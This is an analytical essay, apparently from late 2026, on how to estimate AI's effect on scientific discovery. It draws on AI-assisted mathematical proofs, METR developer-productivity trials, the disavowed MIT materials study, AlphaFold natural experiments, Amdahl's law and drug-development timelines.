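In his letter announcing the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says he planned to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example is the length of a chain of constructions, called theta lifts, that the proof uses to imitate a step from an older argument. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand lifts.

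In August, an unreleased Claude model was asked to attempt the same problem and produced only a related result. That failure is weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but other things also changed between August and November. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result in OpenAI's release, so Anthropic's proof drew on a competitor's work from six weeks earlier. Someone who asks what would have happened without Claude has to decide whether to assume that OpenAI's model would still have existed.

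Human work was just as important to the Navier–Stokes result. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about his own progress on the problem with Alpöge. They were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster and Alpöge might have finished soon afterwards if OpenAI had never tried the problem, so OpenAI could have brought the result forward by only a matter of months. AI as a whole could have brought it forward by much more, since one of the two works at an AI company.

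The outside committee accepted the Yang–Mills proof but objected to how OpenAI presented the proof's origins. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

Another mathematician may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without a company's backing. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript that attempts a different proof of the generalised hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. A commenter on Aaronson's blog wondered whether a human had already found a proof months earlier, in a small fraction of the pages. Famous problems attract many long manuscripts that fail, so this one most likely has a gap that Masullo can't close.

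Still, the manuscript strongly affects any estimate of how many years AI saved. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Masullo's approach would have led to a proof within five years, and otherwise the old rate of 0.59% applied. The median wait without AI is then about 79 years, instead of 117. If the chance was 60%, the median wait is less than five years. Specialists who read the manuscript could narrow down that chance more than any amount of data on old conjectures could, but they have less reason to read it now that a proof exists.

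A broader argument is that the proof reveals more about the problem than about AI, since a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than people thought. Häggström considers this mostly a way of avoiding an uncomfortable conclusion, and quotes a reply from the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares. Soares conceded the point but added that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, other supposedly hard things might be too, including building much better AI. For forecasters, the argument would be persuasive if only one famous problem had been solved. But several were solved in eleven weeks, after decades or more of human effort. All of them would have to have been easier than expected, and improvement in AI is a much simpler explanation.

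### Will other sciences follow?

Mathematics was unusually favourable to AI. A model can attempt thousands of problems in parallel for a few hundred dollars each, and a computer can reject the wrong answers. Nobody has to build an instrument, recruit patients or wait for cells to grow. Several of LEAP's more optimistic panelists had based their forecasts partly on how easy proofs are to check, and they were right about mathematics. The same reasoning implies that progress will be slower in fields where results take longer to check.

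An 83-page physics paper from the same month proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, and VentureBeat describes it as unverified and actively contested. Lean could in principle confirm that the equations follow from the assumptions, but only observations can show whether gravity behaves that way, and measuring quantum effects of gravity is extremely difficult. A forecaster could have settled a question about the Riemann hypothesis within a day of the announcement, whereas an equally clear question about quantum gravity might stay open for decades, even if the paper is correct.

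AI's progress with proofs also extends to some theoretical physics. Also in November, the physicist Nathaniel Craig and GPT-6 Astra made progress on placing the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points in space and time. Astra led the detailed proof work, and parts of it have Lean versions. Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", with major questions remaining. Theoretical work of this kind could speed up almost as much as mathematics has, because much of it consists of proofs.

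Applying the hazard ratio from mathematics to sciences that depend on experiments could produce very misleading forecasts. In the earlier example, a physics question has to wait ten years for a detector and then has a hazard rate of 10% a year. If AI multiplies that rate by 42, as in the Millennium estimate, but can't speed up construction, the median wait falls from 16.9 years to 10.2. A forecaster who forgot the detector and applied the same multiple from today would expect an answer within two months.

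## Can experiments and records measure AI's effect on research?

AI's effect on mathematics in autumn 2026 was large enough to see even in a rough comparison with the past. Smaller effects, and effects in sciences where results take years, are harder to see without a comparison group. Researchers can form one in three main ways.

| Design | What stands in for the world without AI | What has to be true |
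|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of tasks | The same people's other tasks, done without AI | People submit all their tasks, including those where AI helps most |
| Random or staggered access for laboratories | Laboratories that don't have the tool yet | These laboratories carry on as usual, and the others' use of AI neither helps nor harms them |
| Comparison of fields | A similar field that gained little from the tool | Both fields would have grown at the same rate without it |

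With staggered access, every laboratory eventually gets the tool, in an order set by lottery. In the first two designs, chance decides who uses AI, so the groups differ only by luck at the start. Comparisons between fields lack random assignment, so researchers have to argue that the two fields were alike in the ways that matter.

### A trial with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they typically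 recorded their screens as they worked.

| | Change in working time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so even a developer who remembers the hours perfectly has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Scientists who estimate that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week have the same problem. The trial doesn't show how wrong they are, because an error of 39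 percentage points among 16 programmers can't be used to correct estimates by other people doing other work.

Counting lines of code would also have been misleading, because developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though they finished more slowly. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, and by measuring how long the tasks took.

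The 19% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. It also depends on an adjustment for difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Before Becker and colleagues made that adjustment, those tasks took 34% longer. The result is also dated, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They worked on projects they knew very well, with over a million lines of code, and Becker and colleagues warned that better tools or less familiar code could produce a speed-up.

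### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers now refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

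Some of this had happened in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Suppose, for example, that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 5% on seven tasks in ten and by 60% on the other three. If developers keep those three out of the trial, it will show a saving of 5%, when the true average is 21.5%. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raised the overall estimate from about 6% to 20% by allowing for missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up, so 20% isn't a best guess.

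This problem grows as AI improves, since researchers have to pay people more to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers then couldn't hold back individual tasks, but more of the keenest AI users would probably refuse to join.

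Surveys cost much less than experiments. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap makes sense if AI leads people to do quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive chart of their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

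### The laboratory experiment that MIT disavowed

Tasks that take two hours can't show whether a laboratory discovers more over several years. To find out, researchers would have to give AI to some laboratories or scientists and not others, and follow both groups for years. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes one such trial, which is meant to give half its participants an AI research tool for about two years. The participants are mainly doctoral students and junior female economists. The trial runs until June 2028 and has no results yet.

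In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to have done this already, on a far larger scale. It claimed to have data on 1,018 scientists at a large American company. Starting in May 2022, the company had supposedly given teams an AI tool for designing materials, in three waves assigned at random. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more product prototypes. The best scientists were said to have nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

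If the study's claims had been true, it would have been close to ideal evidence, because it described randomly assigned access to AI, real discoveries and a link from new materials to products. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, who wrote it, was a second-year doctoral student at MIT. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress.

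In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper's integrity. They took the matter to MIT, which investigated. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The two economists added that nobody should rely on the findings, so the percentages above are not evidence of AI's effect on research.

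That November, Dugan and Lahart reported in the Wall Street Journal article *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the whole study. He had told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan thought large enough, denied running such an experiment or sharing data with him. Corning had also complained about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. The number of teams of scientists also fell from 421 in an early draft to 221 in a draft five months later.

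Several checks could have exposed the problem sooner. A supervisor could have contacted the company through an address found independently, or asked for the raw files and compared them with each draft. A materials scientist could have read the paper before economists promoted it. BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), by a writer with a background in materials science, points out that it makes little sense to measure the novelty of metal alloys, polymers and other very different materials on a single scale, as the paper did. Nearly every result was also clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of real laboratories.

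Statistical tests did not protect readers, because they assume that the data are genuine. MIT's review was confidential, so readers had no warning while it was under way. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* connects the case with several documents, including a Congressional Research Service report from late March 2025, nearly two months before MIT spoke publicly. Forecasters who took their estimate of AI's effect from this paper should remove that estimate and check whether their other sources relied on the paper.

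### AlphaFold as a natural experiment

AlphaFold's release provides good evidence from real science because it affected some proteins much more than others. In July 2021, Google DeepMind began publishing predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. The predictions added a lot of information about proteins whose structures were unknown, but little about those whose structures had already been determined by experiments.

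Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the proteins with known structures as the comparison group. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted papers about each one, leaving out papers that only reported a structure. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares growth in the two groups. Suppose papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 130 a year, while papers on solved ones rose from 1,000 to 1,100. The solved group grew by 10%, so without AlphaFold the unsolved group would presumably have reached 110. The estimated effect would be 130/110, or an 18% increase.

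The estimated increases were 16% to 25%, depending on how papers about several proteins were counted, and 35% to 40% by 2024. The method assumes that paper counts for both groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. They did so before 2021, which supports the assumption, but the solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each and may have differed in other ways.

A relative increase can occur without an increase in total research. About 8% of the proteins had known structures, but each attracted so many papers that solved and unsolved proteins received roughly equal amounts of research. Suppose each group had 1,000 papers a year and AlphaFold led scientists to move 100 of them from solved to unsolved proteins. Unsolved proteins would then have 1,100 papers and solved proteins 900, a relative increase of 22% with no change in the total. Hill and Stein therefore describe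 their finding as a shift in the direction of research.

Another puzzle is that only about 2% of protein papers cited AlphaFold's main publications by 2024. The rate was about 50% higher for papers on unsolved proteins, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused the shift. But the 35% rise in papers on unsolved proteins means that roughly a quarter of them were additional, a far larger share than cited AlphaFold. Hill and Stein suggest that many users don't cite it, but something else may also have contributed to the rise.

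The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, compared researchers rather than proteins. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) matched researchers whose work built on AlphaFold with similar structural biologists whose work did not. The table shows their results beside Hill and Stein's.

| Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on proteins without a known structure | Proteins with one | 16% to 25% more |
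| Early drug tests on those proteins | Proteins with a known structure | No clear change |
| Experimental structures from the whole field | The years before AlphaFold's release | Almost no change |
| Experimental structures from AlphaFold users | Other structural biologists | 45% to 49% more |
| Papers by AlphaFold users | Other structural biologists | 2.5% more for individuals, 5.1% for laboratories |

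AlphaFold's users submitted far more structures than their colleagues, yet the field as a whole produced them at about the same rate as before. The simplest explanation is that productive researchers were more likely to take up AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that, even after matching, its users may have been more innovative or better funded. Google DeepMind (2025) cites their study as an "independent analysis" suggesting that users "see an increase of over 40%" in novel structures. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* describes the study as commissioned, which doesn't make it wrong. Still, Hill and Stein's result is more convincing because they compared groups of proteins instead of scientists who had chosen whether to use AlphaFold.

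The way scientists obtain structures can also change while the number of structures stays steady. In x-ray crystallography, researchers can save work by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. For proteins with no known relative, just under half of the projects used this shortcut before AlphaFold, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points because predicted structures could serve as the starting point. The kind of protein scientists studied changed as well. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. That comparison assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued.

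When no comparison group exists, people often estimate what would have happened without AI by extending an old trend. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that at the pace of 1994 to 2016, protein prediction would have reached AlphaFold's accuracy only in the 2070s. This assumes that the slow progress of those 22 years would have continued for another 50, and that nobody else would have found a better method.

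### More output or more important discoveries?

None of these AlphaFold studies counts breakthroughs. Hill and Stein's measure counts papers about each protein, regardless of their importance. One of their examples is the work of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg cells fuse. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein led her team to propose that three sperm proteins join together to recognise a protein on the egg, and experiments confirmed it. The resulting paper was about eight proteins. Depending on the counting method, it adds one paper or an eighth of a paper to each protein's total, the same as a routine paper about those eight proteins would.

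Gains for individual scientists may come with losses for science as a whole. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published more and advanced faster in their careers, but that research collectively covered a narrower range of topics. AI may draw scientists to the areas with the most data, according to Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress*. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect on protein research, perhaps because it supplied data where there had been none. Neither the number of papers nor the range of topics measures whether scientists settled more of the questions they had named as important.

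### How many breakthroughs would a test need?

There are usually too few breakthroughs to measure AI's effect by counting them directly. To illustrate, we can calculate how many breakthroughs we would need to detect a doubled rate when comparing two equally long periods, one before AI and one with it. We use a one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't risen.

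Suppose breakthroughs occur independently, with m expected in the first period and 2m in the second. The square root of each count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, whatever the expected number, so the difference between the two square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Doubling the expected count raises its square root by (√2 − 1)√m, or 0.414√m. For the chosen error rates, this increase must equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations, or 1.76. Solving for m gives about 18 expected breakthroughs in the first period and 36 in the second.

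The next table applies this to the lists and solution rates from earlier sections, assuming that new problems replace solved ones.

| List | Chance of a solution per problem per year | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|
| Six remaining Millennium problems | 0.65% | 460 years |
| 84 open conjectures | 0.59% | 36 years |
| 500 leading problems | 0.59% | 6 years |
| 3,000 problems | 0.59% | 1 year |

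With a quarter as many events, the test would miss a real doubling about two times in three, so "no significant change" would be very weak evidence that AI had no effect. If solutions come in clusters, with each new method settling two problems at once, the test needs about twice as many solutions. A reliable historical record helps, because if the old rate is known exactly, the test needs only 9 expected breakthroughs at that rate instead of 18.

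The number of events needed to detect an effect depends mostly on its size. Detecting a 50% increase, the average implied by the Genesis target, takes about 61 expected events before the increase and 92 after. Detecting a fivefold increase takes only about 2 before and 10 after, though the formula is rough for such small numbers. A handful of famous proofs could therefore be enough to detect a very large effect in mathematics, while a doubling in a field with one breakthrough every few years could go unnoticed for decades. A statistically significant increase shows only that the rate rose, which may be because there were more researchers.

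### Measures that stand in for breakthroughs

Breakthroughs are rare, so researchers usually count something more common that is supposed to lead to them, such as papers, patents, protein structures or promising drug candidates. These intermediate measures provide large samples and quick results. They work only if AI changes the measure and the number of breakthroughs in the same proportion, which it often does not.

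AI can add research output of lower value. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and one in 100 leads to a breakthrough, for a total of ten. If AI doubles the number of papers, but only one in 500 of the extra papers leads to a breakthrough, the total rises to 12, an increase of 20%. Data from before AI would not have revealed the lower rate, because they cover only the earlier kind of paper.

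A gain at one stage of research may also fail to produce a gain at the next. Hill and Stein found more basic research on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted, but no clear increase in tests of whether possible drugs bind to them. Scientists may first need to learn what these proteins do in the body. The drug data are also noisy and omit much of the work inside companies, so an increase may have gone unrecorded. We would expect more drugs if we counted only basic papers, but might see no medical benefit from AlphaFold if we counted only binding tests. Drugs take so long to develop that it is too early to tell which conclusion is right.

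The best safeguard is to choose several measures of progress towards a discovery and write them down before the results arrive. For a new drug, these could be confirming that a protein plays a role in the disease, finding a molecule that binds to it and completing a successful first trial in patients. Specialists could also judge the importance of a random sample of results without knowing which involved AI. This would be slower than counting papers but would help to show whether AI had changed how important a typical paper is.

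### When almost everyone uses AI

A comparison group has to work without AI, and by late 2026 few researchers do. In an experiment, some people assigned to do so will use AI anyway, and some of those given access won't use it. Suppose AI lets a laboratory complete 40 more experiments a year, and 95% of the laboratories with official access use it, but so do 70% of the others. The two groups then differ on average by only 0.25 × 40 = 10 experiments a year. Because that is a quarter of the full effect, a trial needs about 16 times as many laboratories to detect it.

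Spillovers can distort the result in either direction. If laboratories without AI read papers and use data from those with it, they benefit too, and the measured effect is too small. Competition can make it too large. If two groups of laboratories race to answer the same 100 questions, each might answer 50 without AI. If one group gets AI and answers 80 first, it appears four times as productive as the other, although science still has only 100 answers. The answers may have come sooner, but counting how many each group got first doesn't show how much sooner. Assigning AI to whole fields would reduce both problems, but there are few fields to assign.

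Hill and Stein's approach works even when everyone has access, because it compares subjects that gained a lot with subjects that gained little. They liken it to research on barbed wire, which nearly all American farmers adopted but which mattered most where wood for fences was scarce. A similar study of language models might compare problems that depend on searching a vast literature with problems that depend on slow experiments. Such a comparison misses any benefit that both groups share.

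Experimenters can also measure the value of the newest system, which doesn't require recreating a world without AI. A company could release a new model to a random half of the laboratories that apply, six months before the rest, while everyone keeps the old model. The laboratories that wait correspond to the frozen baseline, in which AI is held at a stated date. Few researchers would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to give up a tool they already use.

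Mathematics would suit a version that randomises problems instead of people. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, and could have withheld 2,000 of them at random. At the old rate of 0.59% a year, mathematicians would be expected to solve about 18 of the withheld problems in 18 months, enough for the test above to detect a doubling. Mathematicians would have used public AI models on these problems, so the comparison would have measured what OpenAI's internal model added to the public ones. A rival company could have spoiled the experiment by solving the withheld problems first.

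## Do faster research tasks bring discoveries forward?

A discovery requires every step to be finished, including the slow ones. AI can save scientists many hours without bringing a discovery forward by much if those hours are saved on steps that were already quick.

### The limit set by the slow steps

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on several of them at once. The same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, applies to research. Suppose a project takes T years, its stages follow one another, and AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s. That part now takes pT/s years and the rest still takes (1 − p)T, so the project takes T × (1 − p + p/s) years. The overall speed-up is 1/(1 − p + p/s), which can't exceed 1/(1 − p) however large s is.

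The table applies it to an invented ten-year project with three years of design and seven of trials.

| What AI does | Design | Trials | Total | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | 10 | |
| Makes design 10 times as fast | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Makes design 100 times as fast | 0.03 | 7 | 7.03 | 2.97 |
| Makes trials twice as fast | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Making design ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.37 times as fast. Speeding up design by another factor of ten saves about three more months, and even instant design would save less time than cutting the length of the trials in half.

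The limit assumes that the times of successive stages add up. A blog post by seongokryu, *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, instead calculates scientific productivity by multiplying the productivities of four stages. It concludes that the weakest stage holds back the whole, and gives AlphaFold and slow clinical trials as an example. The conclusion is reasonable but doesn't follow from the formula. If output were a product, making design ten times as productive would multiply discoveries by ten, however slow the trials were.

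Amdahl's law also assumes that the project keeps the same steps and is as likely to succeed as before. AI could bring a discovery forward by more than the law predicts if it makes a slow step unnecessary or chooses candidates that are less likely to fail.

### What seven hours a week are worth

Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Assuming a 50-hour week, that is about 14% of their time. A ten-year project made up entirely of such work would finish about 1.4 years sooner. If the project instead had three years of such work, for design, and seven years of waiting for trials, it would finish about five months sooner.

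The real saving could be smaller because people have to check AI's output. In an interview for Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu said that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it saves just over five hours.

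The survey covered 637 researchers in the US and Britain. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, rounds the 41% up to "nearly half".

A growing backlog means ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them. Suppose a laboratory has 40 ideas a year, tests 20 and finds that two are right. If AI gives it 400 ideas of the same quality, it will still test 20 and make two discoveries. It will make four if AI also helps it choose ideas that are right twice as often. The survey doesn't show whether AI is helping scientists choose better ideas or only giving them more. Scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which might raise the success rate but lead to less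 important discoveries.

Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech ran the study. All three of its lead authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The companies' commercial interest and the recruitment method are both reasons to be cautious about the seven hours. They are weaker reasons to doubt the bottlenecks, since Google gains little from reporting that laboratories can't keep up.

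In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. They found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and they warn that gains in only some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

The study also asked users to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of 250 respondents, 97.6% expected AI to bring it forward, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). The question is better than most because it includes a baseline and asks about timing. But respondents could be right to expect the discovery sooner even if AI saved only a few months, since by Amdahl's law the steps AI doesn't speed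 up limit the total time saved.

Even an excellent idea may replace only part of the work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade studying how certain superbugs pass on their resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, which returned five possible explanations within two days. It ranked the team's own unpublished answer first. Having that answer at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to test it. The two days should therefore be compared with the time they spent looking for the hypothesis, not with the whole project.

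### Where the years go in drug development

Drug development is the most important case in which trials take longer than design. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimated the length and success rate of each stage at large drug companies.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1 | 80% |
| Turning it into a promising series | 1.5 | 75% |
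| Improving the best molecules | 2 | 85% |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1: mainly safety, in a few people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2: first real test of whether it works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3: large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| All stages | 13.5 | 4% |

Human trials and approval take eight of the 13.5 years. The notes to LEAP's drug question gave a longer average for trials and approval, 10.5 years. If AI made the first three stages ten times as fast, the 13.5-year total would fall to about 9.5 years. Even that is optimistic, because chemists still have to make and test the molecules. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can do "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

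AI might save more time by preventing failures. At these rates, only 12 in 100 drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If better choices of target and molecule raised the success rate in phase 2 from 34% to 50%, the number would rise to 17. Patients would then wait less time for the first drug that works, although no single drug would arrive sooner. Suppose one candidate for a disease enters trials each year. On average, it takes 8.6 candidates to get the first success at the old rate and 5.8 at the new one, so a treatment arrives 2.7 years sooner, which equals the saving from tenfold faster design in the ten-year project.

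There is little evidence yet that AI has raised the phase 2 success rate. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) counted successes in 21 of 24 completed phase 1 trials, well above the usual rate, but in only 4 of 10 phase 2 trials. With ten trials, the 95% interval for the phase 2 rate runs from 12% to 74%, so AI could have doubled the usual rate or lowered it.

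Individual results since then have been more encouraging. In June 2025, researchers from Insilico Medicine published a phase 2 trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI had helped to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In the 12-week trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 ml in lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. Each of those two groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit.

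Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further: the drug company Takeda announced in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its designers used Schrödinger's software, which combines physics calculations with machine learning, and finished the molecule before ChatGPT existed. It would probably not count under LEAP's definition, which requires AI capabilities from after 2022, although many people would call it AI-designed.

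The median expert in LEAP forecast that AI-discovered drugs would account for 25% of new-drug sales in 2040, and the median superforecaster forecast 45%. At the average pace, a drug approved at the end of 2039 would have entered trials in mid-2029. So even the 2040 forecast depends mostly on how companies find drugs in the 2020s, and little on the AI of the 2030s.

The superforecasters' figure may be higher because they read "AI-discovered" broadly, as was common among panelists with high forecasts. By 2029 almost every company may use AI somewhere in its search for drugs, so someone who reads the term broadly could forecast 45% without expecting AI to find better drugs. The experts may have used a narrower meaning, or may have seen too many promising methods produce disappointing results in phase 2. In either case, the forecast doesn't measure acceleration. If AI replaced older methods everywhere,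 AI-discovered drugs could approach 100% of sales even if there were no more drugs than before and none arrived earlier.

### Could AI slow science down?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that speeding up research tasks may even delay discoveries. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but several studies find that breakthroughs have not kept pace. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the production-progress paradox and blame incentives that reward scientists for publishing a lot. They expect AI to widen the gap because it makes papers easier to produce. AI also lets researchers use software and statistical methods they don't fully understand, which leads to errors that others build on.

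AI can slow science only if the extra papers do some harm, such as using up specialists' attention. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which ten are important, and its specialists have time to judge 1,000 carefully. AI then doubles the number of papers and raises the number of important ones to 12. If the specialists still read 1,000, chosen at random, they will notice only about six of the important ones, 40% fewer than before. If AI can help them find the papers worth reading, the loss shrinks or disappears. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI makes papers easier to check as well as easier to write.

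Whether faster research tasks bring discoveries forward also depends on why breakthroughs have lagged behind papers. Bloom and colleagues' work on falling research productivity suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. If that is the main cause, science needs ever more effort to keep its pace, and AI would help by supplying it at low cost. If the main cause is that careers depend on publication counts, more effort will mostly produce more papers. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is much stronger if the second explanation is right, but we can't tell which is right from the growth in papers alone.

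Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* discusses the finding that scientists who use AI publish more while research as a whole covers fewer topics, but stresses that these are associations. Scientists may have moved to popular topics first, then taken up AI because everyone there used it.

The essay has drawn few direct replies. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post that links to it, thinks the topic is worth discussing but calls the introduction and framing misleading. The criticism has some merit, because the essay opens with predictions that AI will cure cancer or deliver a century of progress in a decade, and those predictions are about much more capable AI than scientists had in July 2025. Most of the essay's argument concerns people who use AI to write papers, so it could be right about them and still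 be a poor guide to systems that do the research themselves.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes a milder claim, that large gains will take longer than AI's leaders expect. Blekhman compares AI with earlier technologies that were slow to raise productivity. One prediction Blekhman disputes is Dario Amodei's, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires 1 − p, the share of present time taken up by steps that AI can't shorten, to be at most 0.1. In drug development, trials and approval take about 60% of the time. Amodei can be right only if AI shortens the trials too, or if most progress in biology doesn't depend on them.

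OpenAI's October 2026 release brought the feared flood of papers to mathematics, but with it came solutions to problems that mathematicians had long considered important. This refutes any general claim that easily produced AI output can't bring progress. It is a weak test of Kapoor and Narayanan's mechanism, though, because Lean can automatically reject errors in proofs, and most sciences have no similar way to check a result, such as a link between diet and heart disease.

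### AI research as a test case

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how much it relies on experiments. Much of the work is writing code, which AI does well, but researchers must also run experiments on scarce and expensive chips. AI companies keep unusually good records of their own progress, but the evidence still conflicts.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

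Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. He said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions between 13 October and 18 November.

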